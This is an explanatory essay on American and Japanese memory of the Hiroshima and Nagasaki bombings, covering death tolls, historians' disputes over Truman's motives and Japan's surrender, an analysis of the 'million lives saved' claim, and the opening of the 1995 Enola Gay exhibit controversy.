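# How the United States and Japan remember the atomic bombings, and what an AI disaster might be made to teach

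## What happened in August 1945, and what do historians still dispute?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people within a few months, most of them civilians. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, ending the Second World War. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Americans have mostly remembered the bombings as the act that ended the war and saved the lives an invasion would have taken, while Japanese people have mostly remembered them as suffering that obliges their country to speak for peace.

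Scholars use the term collective memory for an account like this, which a group shares, teaches and commemorates. It can differ a good deal from what historians establish about the same event. Much of the difference comes from the frame, which is the teller's choice of cause, victims, moral and remedy. Euronews' *Hiroshima marks 81 years since atomic bombing* (2026), a news report on that year's ceremony, had two titles. The one on the page included the words "as mayor deplores pursuit of nuclear weapons", and the one for sharing on social media included "atomic bombing that ended WWII". The two titles suggest different morals, and the second also states as fact that the bombing ended the war, which historians have disputed for decades.

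### From the firebombing to the surrender

By the summer of 1945, before the atomic bomb was used, each American service had its own idea of how the war with Japan would end. The air force was burning Japan's cities one after another. Its worst raid, on the night of 9 March, killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo. The historian of science Stanley Goldberg (1995) recounts in *The Debacle of the Enola Gay Exhibit* that by 1 June it had firebombed more than thirty cities, and that Curtis LeMay, the general in charge, expected to run out of targets by September. The navy believed that its blockade alone would bring surrender. The army was preparing an invasion, Operation Downfall, which was to begin on the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November and continue near Tokyo in 1946.

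Historians can closely reconstruct the weeks that followed from declassified records. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), compiled for the National Security Archive in Washington, includes many of them. In mid-July American codebreakers read cables in which Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, told his ambassador in Moscow that the emperor wanted Soviet help in ending the war. Tokyo did not know that Stalin had already promised his allies to attack Japan. On 16 July American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. On 25 July the army ordered that the first bomb be dropped on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, and that more follow as soon as they were ready. A second attack therefore needed no new decision from President Harry Truman.

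The next day the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. A draft had promised that Japan could keep its emperor, but the final text left that promise out. Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told journalists that his government would ignore the declaration.

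The Hiroshima bomb exploded at 8:15 a.m. with the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive. Japan's cabinet met the next day and sent a team to investigate. On 8 August the Soviet Union declared war, and within hours its troops were invading Manchuria, the part of China that Japan had turned into a puppet state. On 9 August the crew carrying the second bomb could not attack Kokura, their main target, and bombed Nagasaki instead. That night Emperor Hirohito sided with the ministers who would accept the Potsdam terms if the throne survived. On 10 August Truman halted further atomic attacks, and his government sent Japan a reply that did not rule out keeping the emperor. Hirohito intervened again on 14 August, and Japan surrendered.

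A British embassy telegram of 14 August describes Truman weighing a third atomic bomb only hours before the surrender notice reached him. The National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, published it in 2017 as *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret*.

### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll cluster around two totals. The low estimate is about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020), traces it to American government and military studies of the 1940s. The high estimate, about 140,000 and 70,000, comes from Japanese and international scientists who reworked the count in the 1970s. News agencies now usually print the high figures, as the Associated Press did in *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (ABC News, 2026).

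The two totals differ mainly because nobody knows how many people were in the cities when they were bombed. The American teams worked out, partly from school records, what share of people had died at each distance from the explosion, then applied those rates to an estimate of the population. Any group left out of that estimate was therefore left out of the death toll too. The later study tried to include Korean forced labourers, commuters and others missing from wartime statistics. Stafford Warren, the doctor who led the first American count, told Congress that he was embarrassed to have nothing better than a guess. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two totals, since both are uncertain and their average is no more likely to be right than either. He also notes that writers who stress the need for the bombings tend to cite the low total, while those who stress the victims' suffering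 tend to cite the high one.

Terrain explains part of the difference between the cities. Hiroshima lies on a flat delta, whereas mountain ridges shielded much of Nagasaki, according to UCLA's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Death Toll*. A much larger number also circulates, the 353,639 names now on Hiroshima's register of victims (*Hiroshima Marks 81st Anniversary, Renews Nuclear-Free World Call*, 2026). The city adds survivors to the register as they die, from whatever cause, so the total does not measure deaths in 1945.

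### Why the United States used the bombs

Arguments about Hiroshima tend to treat three questions as one: why American leaders used the bombs, whether the bombs made Japan surrender, and whether something else could have ended the war. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Truman may have wanted above all to save lives and still have been wrong about what would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender, and the bombs may have brought about the surrender even though a better option was available.

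Historians usually divide themselves into an orthodox camp, which holds that the bombs ended the war and were the least bad choice available, and a revisionist camp, which doubts that they were necessary or that ending the war was their only purpose. Richard Frank is a leading defender of the first view and Gar Alperovitz of the second. Others draw on both. J. Samuel Walker, for example, thinks American leaders had real reasons not to soften their surrender terms and could not count on a Soviet attack to finish the war. Both points weaken Alperovitz's case, but Walker still considers it an open question whether the bomb was needed to win on terms Washington could accept.

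Alperovitz explains the bombings as "atomic diplomacy", arguing that Truman and his advisers had other ways to end the war and used the bomb largely to gain leverage over Moscow. Evidence supports part of this view. In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wrote in his diary that the bomb would be the "master card" in diplomacy, and Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, by which time the bomb would have been tested. According to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026), James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that summer, said in the 1960s that the aim had been to end the war before the Russians got in. Robert Maddox, among others, denies that the date of the meeting had anything to do with intimidating the Soviets. The historian Barton Bernstein takes the diplomatic evidence seriously but gives diplomacy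 a smaller role. He argues that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited with the presidency, that the bomb would and should be used.

Goldberg, who was writing a biography of Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, thought that the search for one true motive was itself the mistake. The records, he argued, support at least six:

1. Momentum. A secret enterprise had run for three years and cost two billion dollars, and nobody told it to stop.
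2. Reputation. Scientists and officers who had put the project ahead of every other wartime need faced an angry Congress if it produced nothing of use.
3. Ambition. Some of them saw in it a quick route to advancement.
4. Experiment. Planners kept the target cities free of other bombing and wanted them large enough for the full effects to be measurable.
5. Diplomacy. A quick end would limit the Soviet share in the Pacific settlement and serve as a warning over Europe.
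6. Humanity. A shorter war would mean a net saving of lives.

Goldberg called the decision over-determined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. He could support the less noble motives with the words of people involved. In March 1945 Byrnes, who did not yet know what the project was for, warned President Roosevelt that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". After the war Groves wrote to a friend, with evident relief, that the great congressional investigation would now never happen. Goldberg's list does not establish how much each motive mattered, because different people had different motives, and one that appears in a general's letters may not have mattered to the president at all. The list does rule out the claims that saving lives was the only reason or just a pretext.

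In the newest major work, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) questions how much Truman actually decided. He argues that Truman inherited a project that ran without him, did not understand its plans, and made only one choice, which was to back Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, the old capital. According to a review by Ross (2026), *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, the book argues that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, leaving Truman to believe that he had chosen a military target over a city. Truman therefore probably believed his own announcement that the bomb had hit "a military base". In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein adds that Truman learned the truth only on 8 August and had no warning of the Nagasaki attack, which was already under way. On this reading, Truman's first informed decision about the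 bomb was his order to stop using it, which he explained to his cabinet by describing his horror at killing "all those kids".

This is an inference about what Truman believed, and Wellerstein claims only that it is more likely than not. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* cites two pieces of evidence for it. Stimson's notes never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement prepared for the president named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". But Burr's documents cover a meeting on 6 June at which Stimson told Truman of his doubts about bombing cities and killing civilians. Bernstein and Frank had also noticed that Truman talked of military objectives, and they left open the possibility that he was deceiving himself. The British telegram of 14 August also fits the inference poorly, since it describes Truman considering another bomb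 after he knew what the first two had done. Even so, the records give little support to the older view that Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion and chose the bomb, and Bernstein had been saying so for years.

### Whether the bombs caused the surrender

The evidence on this question is Japanese and covers a few days. Sadao Asada, a Japanese historian, holds that the shock of Hiroshima moved the emperor and the civilian leaders to end the war before the Soviets attacked. Frank calls the Soviet intervention significant but not decisive. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet intervention mattered more than the bombs. Hasegawa, who reads Russian and Japanese sources, fits neither American camp. He thinks the bombs mattered less than the orthodox account requires, and that neither event alone forced Japan to surrender.

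Hasegawa's case rests on what Japan's leaders did between the morning of 6 August and the morning of 9 August. After the cabinet meeting of 7 August, Togo cabled Moscow again to press for an answer to Japan's request for mediation, continuing the policy Japan had followed before Hiroshima. On 8 August the emperor told Togo that Japan must not miss the chance to end the war by "bargaining" for better conditions. Asada takes this to mean bargaining with the Allies and inserts those words in brackets. Hasegawa replies that Japan was then trying to bargain only with the Soviet government. The Supreme War Council, the small group of ministers and commanders who had to agree on any surrender, did not meet until the Soviets had attacked. Hasegawa also argues that the leaders were ready to sacrifice millions more of their people to preserve the *kokutai*, the national polity with the emperor at its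 centre, so the number of dead in Hiroshima did not sway them.

Hasegawa has more trouble explaining away the evidence that the bomb prompted the surrender. Suzuki's chief aide said in one account that, before anyone in Tokyo knew of the Soviet attack, the prime minister had ordered the council to meet on 9 August to discuss ending the war. Hasegawa grants that the bomb strengthened Suzuki's resolve but thinks Suzuki still hoped for Moscow's help. The emperor also cited a "new and most cruel bomb" in his surrender message, though American Heritage's essay treats this as a convenient excuse that let the army give up without admitting defeat in the field.

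Hasegawa's account of 7 and 8 August seems well supported. The telegram was sent at the time, while much of the testimony for the bomb's effect comes from men who had reason to protect the emperor's reputation after the war. (Hasegawa's quotation from Suzuki's biography, in which the Soviet attack settles the matter, is also hindsight.) His claim that the Soviet attack was the stronger motive is less convincing, because the government had already lived with Hiroshima for three days when the attack came, and nobody can observe the effect of either event without the other. Herbert Bix does not rank the two and suggests that together they made the court fear for the survival of the imperial house.

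### Whether the war could have ended another way

Promising that the emperor could stay was the alternative with the best-placed supporters. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, told Truman in June that silence on the point would prolong the war and lead to many deaths. Alperovitz argues that such a promise, together with a Soviet declaration of war, would have been enough to end the war, and that American leaders knew it. The intercepted cables are evidence against his view. In July Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, urged his government to accept unconditional surrender provided only that the imperial house survived, and Togo refused. Frank adds that the army wanted terms that would let it one day rise again, which no Allied government would have granted. Bix thinks a promise would probably not have worked.

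Hasegawa's version is more careful and harder to dismiss. He argues that the war might have ended sooner, possibly without the bombs, if Truman had promised a constitutional monarchy and also asked Stalin to sign the Potsdam Declaration. Togo turned Sato down while still hoping for Soviet mediation, and Stalin's signature would have ended that hope at once. Hasegawa also argues that the Soviet attack alone might have brought surrender before November, but that the bombs alone would not have. As he says, these are guesses about a badly divided government.

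Some of the bomb project's scientists proposed demonstrating the weapon on a desert or barren island first. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb's design, preferred early military use, and no one can know how Tokyo would have responded to a demonstration. The remaining option was to wait. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November even without the bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Even American Heritage's essay, which condemns the bombings, finds that unlikely. Waiting would also have meant more deaths in Japan's blockaded and burning cities and in the parts of Asia it still occupied. Frank told The Moscow Times (2010) that the alternatives gave no assurance of when the war would end and "carried a far higher price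 in human death and suffering".

An invasion was less certain than it appears in popular accounts. Frank and Bernstein, who disagree about much else, both point to intelligence on the Japanese build-up in southern Kyushu and argue that by early August American planners had doubts about invading. Historians also dispute how many casualties an invasion would have caused.

The bombing of Nagasaki is harder to defend than that of Hiroshima. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin think Hiroshima and the Soviet attack would have been enough to bring about Japan's surrender, and that Washington could have avoided the second bombing if it had not left the schedule to Groves. Maddox answers that a second bomb stopped Japan's hardliners from explaining away the first. Hasegawa finds little sign that the news from Nagasaki changed anyone's position in Tokyo.

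These alternatives were all American, but Japan's government had one too. In an account from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Hasegawa said that it could have accepted the Potsdam terms in July, which would have prevented both the atomic bombings and the Soviet invasion. He and Frank both place the ultimate responsibility with Hirohito and his government.

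## Did the bomb save a million lives?

Frank's argument that every alternative would have killed more people depends on how many would have died if the war had gone on. In American popular memory, the number is often a million, and often a million Americans. Historians have found no military staff estimate from 1945 that predicted so many American deaths. The best-known source of the number is a February 1947 magazine article by Henry Stimson, the retired secretary of war. His figure was for casualties, which in military usage include the wounded and missing as well as the dead.

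### How Stimson came to write the article

Truman's first public claim about saving lives, in a radio address on 9 August 1945, was a vague "thousands and thousands of young Americans". There was little demand for a better number until 1946, when two publications raised doubts about the bombings. The Strategic Bombing Survey published its conclusion about an early surrender in July. In August *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to "Hiroshima", John Hersey's account of the bombing through the experiences of its survivors.

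James Conant, the president of Harvard University and a senior scientific adviser to the bomb project, urged Stimson to answer the critics, according to the introduction to *Stimson on the Bomb*, a set of extracts from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In his letters from these months, Conant worried that schoolteachers would pass the critics' doubts on to the next generation, and that a country ashamed of having used the bomb would lose the diplomatic strength that came from owning it.

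Truman also wanted the critics answered. In December 1946 the physicist Karl Compton, who had sat with Conant on the committee that recommended using the bomb, wrote in *The Atlantic* that it had saved "hundreds of thousands — perhaps several millions — of lives, both American and Japanese". Truman wrote to thank him for "the first sensible statement" on the subject and mentioned that he had asked Stimson to assemble the facts. Emery and Pluff, in *What "Oppenheimer" Misses About The Decision to Drop the Bomb*, treat the effort as a public relations campaign to inflate the casualty numbers. The letters show a coordinated effort to answer critics, but not a decision to invent a figure. Compton's "several millions" also appeared two months before Stimson's million, so the number did not grow steadily.

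McGeorge Bundy, a young man who was helping Stimson with his memoirs and later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, did most of the drafting. Conant commented on the draft, and *Harper's Magazine* published the article under Stimson's name. The article, which a later reprint titles *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*, described Operation Downfall as a campaign that would have lasted until at least late 1946 (Stimson, 1947). Stimson wrote that he had been told the campaign "might be expected to cost over a million casualties, to American forces alone", but he did not say who had told him. He added that enemy casualties would be much larger.

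Stimson's article was more candid than its reputation suggests. He printed his memorandum of 2 July 1945, which advised Truman that a promise to keep the Japanese dynasty would make surrender more likely, so a careful reader could find one of the alternatives to the bomb there. He also wrote that the bombings had killed over a hundred thousand Japanese and that no explanation could change that. But his closing summary contrasted the bomb with "a fight to a finish" against five million Japanese troops, and readers remembered that contrast. The editors let any newspaper or magazine reprint the article free of charge, which helped it spread.

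### From casualties to lives

Stimson's figure of a million was for casualties, not just deaths. American planners' estimates from June 1945 put deaths at about a fifth of casualties. At that rate, his figure implies roughly 200,000 American dead. Later speakers often ignored the difference between casualties and deaths.

Truman's own numbers moved about. In 1953 he told an Air Force historian, James Cate, that General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, had advised him at Potsdam that an invasion would cost at least a quarter of a million casualties and perhaps a million. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, traced the drafts of this letter in the CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan*. Truman's first version had only the quarter of a million. His staff added the million so that he would not seem to contradict Stimson. The letter as published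 still referred to casualties, which Mises Wire, a libertarian site critical of the bombings, converts to between 50,000 and 250,000 deaths. Two years later, in his memoirs, Truman wrote that Marshall had warned of half a million American *lives*. In 1958 he divided the half million differently, into 250,000 Allied and 250,000 Japanese dead, according to a list of such claims in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Is it true that dropping the atomic bomb actually saved a million lives?*

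Later claims were higher than Truman's. The historian Peter Kuznick quotes President George H. W. Bush, who in 1991 praised Truman's "tough calculating decision" for having "spared millions of American lives". In 1995 a member of the crew that bombed Nagasaki said the bombs had saved six million lives, five million of them Japanese.

The 2007 version came from Robert Joseph, a Bush administration envoy for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. At a press conference, a reporter asked what right the United States had to tell other countries how to use nuclear technology after destroying two cities. The State Department's transcript, *Briefing With U.S. Special Envoy for Nuclear Nonproliferation Robert G. Joseph* (2007), records his reply that most historians would agree the bomb had ended a war that would have cost "hundreds of thousands of allied lives" and "literally millions of Japanese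 lives". Sergei Kislyak, the Russian deputy foreign minister beside him, said that historians held more than one view and that Russia did not share this one. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center reported fury in Japan. Motofumi Asai, who directed a peace research institute in Hiroshima, told its reporter that such projections had no basis in fact.

By then the argument had changed along with the number, because most of the lives in Joseph's claim were Japanese. Kuznick observes that Japanese lives played little if any part in the calculations of Truman's circle. That is a fair point about motive, but it has no bearing on whether the bombings saved Japanese lives, since an act can have good effects that nobody intended.

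### What officials estimated during the war

The wartime estimates differ so much partly because some covered the first month on one island and others the whole defeat of Japan. All the numbers in the table are American losses.

| Date | Author | Operation covered | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | Planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the "Saipan ratio") | Destroying the armies defending Japan | Deaths | 500,000, with many times that number wounded |
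| May 1945 | Herbert Hoover, former president | Fighting the war to the end | Deaths | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 15 June 1945 | Joint War Plans Committee | All of Kyushu, after which Japan surrenders | Casualties | 132,500, including 25,000 killed |
| 15 June 1945 | Joint War Plans Committee | Southern Kyushu, then the Tokyo Plain | Casualties | 193,500, including 40,000 killed |
| 15 June 1945 | Joint War Plans Committee | All of Kyushu, then the Tokyo Plain | Casualties | 220,000, including 46,000 killed |
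| 17 June 1945 | General Douglas MacArthur's staff | Southern Kyushu, first 90 days | Battle casualties | 105,050, of which 50,800 in the first 30 days |
| June 1945 | Admiral Chester Nimitz's staff | Kyushu, first 30 days | Casualties | 49,000 |
| 18 June 1945 | Marshall, at the White House | Kyushu, first 30 days | Casualties | No more than on Luzon (31,000) |
| 18 June 1945 | Admiral William Leahy, at the White House | Kyushu | Casualties | 35 percent of the force |
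| 18 June 1945 | Leahy's diary, reporting Marshall's view | Kyushu | Casualties | No more than 63,000 |
| 21 July 1945 | William Shockley, physicist | Defeating Japan by fighting | Both | 1.7 to 4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 800,000 killed |

Truman asked for the June figures after American losses in the battle for the island of Okinawa, which had begun in April, proved far higher than he had expected. On 14 June Leahy, his chief of staff, told the service chiefs that the president wanted an estimate of the killed and wounded and meant to choose the plan that would lose the fewest American lives. This unsettled some of the planners. Admiral Donald Duncan told an army colleague by telephone that it was "late in the day to be making decisions", since the chiefs had already ordered the Kyushu invasion.

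The Joint War Plans Committee called its three totals an "educated guess" and warned strongly that they were uncertain. Within a day, the staff above it had cut the whole table from the paper. A general then substituted the losses from four recent island battles. Marshall asked MacArthur for his staff's figures, received the 105,050, and cabled again to stress how much casualties worried Truman. MacArthur replied that his staff had only been planning for supplies and that real losses would be lower, but he gave no number of his own. MacEachin thinks the planners withheld their totals because they feared how Truman would react. In *Too Many Purple Hearts* (Clubb, Giangreco and Moore, 2001), an exchange of letters, Giangreco and Moore say instead that the planners had found the totals flawed.

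Truman therefore had no estimate of total casualties before the meeting of 18 June, and he seems to have left without one. Marshall said that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed those on Luzon, in the Philippines. Leahy objected that Okinawa, where losses had been 35 percent of the force, was the better guide, and he asked how many men would take part on Kyushu. Marshall answered 766,700. The minutes do not show anyone multiplying the two figures, which gives about 268,000 casualties. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, expected casualties to fall between those on Luzon and Okinawa, or roughly 31,000 to 42,000.

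Leahy's diary for that day makes the picture less clear. He recorded Marshall as expecting no more than 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops. That is about a third of the men, close to Leahy's own rate, but a third of a much smaller force. Whether 35 percent applies to the fighting troops or to everyone in the operation changes the answer fourfold, and the minutes do not settle it. (The Smithsonian's curators adopted the 63,000 in January 1995, to their cost.)

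The June casualty estimates were also out of date by August. They were based on an expected 350,000 Japanese defenders on Kyushu in November. By 2 August American codebreakers had counted 534,000, and the estimate soon reached 600,000. MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the Americans might be attacking at a ratio of one to one, "which is not the recipe for victory". No staff is known to have produced a new casualty estimate for the larger force, so the best-documented figures are probably too low.

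Even as they stood, the June estimates were large. The CIA study compares the planners' estimate of 220,000 casualties with the 63,360 in the first seven weeks in Normandy and the 59,000 in the Battle of the Bulge. Writers who cite the June papers to argue that a million is too high sometimes imply that an invasion would have been bearable, but nothing in those papers supports that.

### Whether the high figures were a postwar invention

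In 1985 and 1986 two writers went through the planning records and concluded that the famous estimates of lives saved were a myth. Rufus Miles, a retired senior civil servant, argued in the journal *International Security* that the bombs had almost certainly saved no more than 20,000 American lives, and perhaps none. His figure was so low because he thought a full invasion was very unlikely. Bernstein, working from the planners' estimates, wrote that no American military planner in 1945 would have put American deaths in an invasion above 200,000, and that many would have said about 40,000. He also made his case in a newspaper article. A reader replied with Miles's point in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Myth of Lives Saved by A-Bombs*, since any estimate based on an invasion, even a low one, assumes that the bombs prevented an invasion.

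D. M. Giangreco, an editor at the US Army journal *Military Review*, replied in a series of articles from 1997 that high casualty estimates had circulated well before Hiroshima. He offers several kinds of evidence, some much better than others.

The Saipan ratio is strong evidence that military planners could imagine losses on that scale. After American forces captured Saipan, a Pacific island, in July 1944, planners for the Joint Chiefs calculated that one American had died there for every seven Japanese soldiers. They reasoned that half a million Americans might die if American forces had to kill all the troops that Japan might use in its home islands. Their arithmetic implies about 3.5 million defenders, nearly all of whom would have to fight to the death. This was a worst case, and it was almost a year old when Truman asked for estimates. Still, it came from the Joint Chiefs' own planners,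 so Bernstein's statement about what planners would have said is correct only because he limited it to 1945.

Shockley's report is weaker. Shockley, a physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, was working for Edward Bowles, one of Stimson's senior aides. According to the History News Network, the historian Robert Newman found the document in the Library of Congress. It was a proposal for a study, as a passage that the bookseller Ptak reprints from Giangreco shows. Shockley wrote that if history showed that nations endure losses as their soldiers do in battle, the United States would probably have to kill five to ten million Japanese and suffer the losses given in the table. He submitted the report after Stimson had left for Potsdam. It shows what a clever analyst with access to classified data thought possible in July 1945, but there is no sign that it influenced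 anyone who mattered.

Giangreco's most important evidence concerns a memorandum that former president Hoover wrote after Truman invited his advice in May 1945. It argued for easier peace terms and twice mentioned the possible loss of 500,000 to 1,000,000 American lives. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* notes that Bernstein had maintained nothing proved Truman ever saw it. Documents from the Truman Library then showed that he had. In American Heritage's *Did Truman Need to Drop the Bomb?*, a summary of his 2003 paper, Giangreco writes that Truman sent the memorandum to Fred Vinson, who ran the office for war production, and then to Stimson, the acting secretary of state Joseph Grew, and the former secretary Cordell Hull. Truman asked the last three for written comments. Hull attacked the peace terms as appeasement, but neither he nor Vinson nor Grew disputed the casualty figure.

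Giangreco takes their silence as agreement. That would be a poor inference on its own, because Truman's question was about the peace terms and none of these men was responsible for estimating losses. The army was responsible for that, and when Stimson passed the memorandum to its staff, they told him that half a million deaths was far too high for the campaign they were planning, and Marshall agreed.

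That answer is the best support for Bernstein's side. It also bears on Stimson's article, because it means that in June 1945 Stimson received Hoover's figure, which implied well over a million casualties. Nobody has shown that he had that figure in mind in 1947, and if he did, he left out that his own army had rejected it.

Giangreco's best-known evidence is the stock of Purple Hearts, the medal given to American service members wounded or killed by an enemy. The government had about half a million of them when the war ended. Giangreco and his co-author Kathryn Moore argued that officials had ordered so many because they expected to need them in Japan. Merrel Clubb, a reader from Montana, objected that the military always orders too much. In the exchange with Clubb and colleagues, Giangreco and Moore replied that Purple Hearts, unlike tent pegs, required scarce metals and skilled workers,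 and that the navy was so short of the medals in 1945 that it had to borrow some from the army. They added that the army was planning to replace 720,000 "dead and evacuated wounded", and that monthly draft calls had risen from 60,000 to 100,000.

This is good evidence that the people in charge of supplies and manpower were preparing for very heavy losses. It is weak evidence of how many deaths they expected, since most Purple Hearts go to the wounded. Supply officers also have reason to plan for more than they expect, because running short is worse than having a surplus. MacArthur used this reasoning to explain away his own staff's figures.

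Giangreco and Moore make a better point about the figure of 31,000 that critics of Truman quote. It covered only the army's losses on Luzon, and Marshall compared it only with the first month on Kyushu. They read "the price we paid in Luzon" as a ratio of one American casualty to five Japanese. For the 350,000 expected defenders, that ratio gives 70,000 American casualties, and the Okinawa ratio of one to two gives 175,000. With 600,000 defenders, the figures become 120,000 and 300,000. Emery and Pluff are therefore wrong to treat 31,000 as the estimate Truman received for the invasion.

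Bernstein answered Giangreco most fully in *Reconsidering Truman's Claim of 'Half a Million American Lives'* (Bernstein, 1999), whose subtitle still called the claim a myth. The sceptics, in words that Giangreco quotes, asked for a high-level document from the months before Hiroshima that gave even 500,000 casualties "in unalloyed form". Hoover's memorandum arguably fails that test, since Hoover held no office and the army disowned his number. But the test has become rather narrow, because a president can be frightened by a number that his staff thinks is wrong. Robert Ferrell, who edited Truman's private papers, had no doubt that Hoover's number troubled Truman.

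Bernstein (2023) raises a stronger objection to the necessity account in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, where he repeats his older point that Truman was not choosing between the bomb and an invasion. A high estimate can explain why Truman and his advisers welcomed anything that might end the war sooner, but it can't show that he weighed a million lives against two cities.

### Working out the number

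What officials expected is one matter, and what the bombs actually saved is another. The second can be written as a sum:

Net lives saved = (*p*₁ × *D*₁) + (*p*₂ × *D*₂) + (*p*₃ × *D*₃) − *B*

Each *p* is the chance that the war would have ended in a particular way without the bomb, and the three chances add up to one. Each *D* is the number of people who would have died after mid-August in that case. *B* is the number of people the bombs killed, between 110,000 and 210,000.

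Without the atomic bombs, the war could have ended in at least three ways. In the first, Japan surrenders in mid-September, four weeks later than it did. In the second, the blockade and conventional bombing bring surrender at the end of the year, after 20 weeks. In the third, American troops land on Kyushu in November and Japan surrenders at the end of the year.

This estimate uses the planners' figure of 25,000 American deaths on Kyushu and leaves out the smaller losses at sea and in the air. It assumes that bombing and hunger would kill 10,000 Japanese a week, or 200,000 over 20 weeks, about as many as would die in two raids like the one on Tokyo in March. At the Okinawa rate of two Japanese soldiers killed for every American casualty, an invasion would add 265,000 deaths. Bernstein cites Newman's estimate that about 100,000 people in all were dying each week, many of them civilians on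 the Asian mainland. Subtracting the 10,000 Japanese leaves 90,000 a week for everyone else.

| Ending without the bomb | American deaths | Japanese deaths | Other deaths, mostly in occupied Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender after 4 weeks | 0 | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| Blockade, 20 weeks | 0 | 200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Invasion of Kyushu, 20 weeks | 25,000 | 465,000 | 1,800,000 |

The ranges below assume a 20 percent chance that the blockade would have ended the war, and vary the chance of invasion. A 10 percent chance of invasion leaves a 70 percent chance of early surrender, and a 60 percent chance of invasion leaves 20 percent. Each range reflects the high and low death tolls for the bombs, and a minus sign means that the bombs killed more people than they saved.

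| Whose deaths count | Invasion 10% likely | Invasion 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| Americans and Japanese | −93,000 to 7,000 | 132,000 to 232,000 |
| Everyone | 699,000 to 799,000 | 1,644,000 to 1,744,000 |

The inputs are rough, and readers can substitute their own. Replacing the planners' 25,000 deaths with Stimson's million casualties, or about 200,000 deaths, raises the number of American lives saved to 20,000 in the first column and 120,000 in the second. The saving reaches a million American lives only if the invasion was certain to happen and would have killed as many Americans as the top of Hoover's range. Joseph's figure of millions of Japanese lives requires something like Shockley's five million dead and at least a 40 percent chance of fighting on that scale.

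If only American and Japanese lives are counted, whether the bombs saved more people than they killed depends on how likely an invasion was. The expected number saved equals the number killed when the chance of invasion is about 31 percent, using the high estimate of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or about 8 percent, using the low one. Both estimates are respectable, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether the bombs saved lives on balance.

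If everyone's deaths are counted, the length of the war matters much more than the invasion. At Newman's rate of 100,000 deaths a week, the bombs killed as many people as one or two more weeks of war would have. Newman defended the bombings, and his rate may well be too high. Hunger and disease would also have continued after a surrender. But even if the figure for occupied Asia were eight times too high, the result in the first column would stay just above zero. However, if Hasegawa is right about the force of the Soviet attack, and it would have made Japan surrender within a week or so without the bombs, then the bombs did not save lives on balance.

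The sum also compares using the bombs only with not using them, and not with the best thing either government could have done. If a promise about the emperor and Stalin's signature on the Potsdam Declaration would have ended the war in July, they would have saved the people of both cities and everyone else who died in the meantime. The sum also treats all deaths alike, which many people reject. Bernstein quotes the philosopher A. C. Grayling, who argued that saving soldiers by killing civilians is morally no different from a soldier using a civilian as a shield.

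No good evidence supports the claim that the bombs saved a million American lives. They very likely saved some American lives, but the number could be anywhere from a few thousand to the low hundreds of thousands. The bombs could have saved a million lives on net only if the war would otherwise have lasted for months and most of the people saved were Chinese, Vietnamese, Indonesian and others living under Japanese occupation, whom Stimson was not writing about.

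## Why was the Smithsonian's Enola Gay exhibit cancelled in 1995?

The argument over invasion casualties contributed to the exhibit's cancellation. The National Air and Space Museum in Washington, part of the Smithsonian Institution, had planned to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the end of the war by displaying the front part of the Enola Gay, the B-29 that bombed Hiroshima. Its curators wanted to explain why the United States had used the bomb and to show what it had done to people on the ground. At the time, the Smithsonian received 72 percent of its budget from the federal government, according to WETA's *How to Exhibit the Enola Gay Was a Decades-Long Struggle* (2025). On 30 January 1995, after a ten-month campaign by veterans' groups, the head of the Smithsonian cancelled the exhibit and promised a much smaller one.

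Most of the detailed accounts come from people who took part in the dispute. The fullest is *Anatomy of a Controversy*, by Edward Linenthal, a historian of war memorials who sat on the exhibit's advisory committee and admits that he did not foresee the dispute. Goldberg sat on the same committee until he resigned in protest. *The Enola Gay and the Smithsonian* is a chronology by the Air Force Association, the lobbying group that led the campaign against the exhibit, so it is more useful for dates than for motives.

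### An aircraft few people wanted to show

The Smithsonian had owned the Enola Gay since 1949 but had done little with it. The bomber stood outdoors at an air base in Maryland from 1953 to 1960, where vandals broke its windows and smashed its instruments. The museum then took it apart and kept it in a warehouse. In 1970 Barry Goldwater, a conservative senator who had been an Army Air Forces pilot in the war, told a congressional hearing that he did not consider it a truly historic aircraft.

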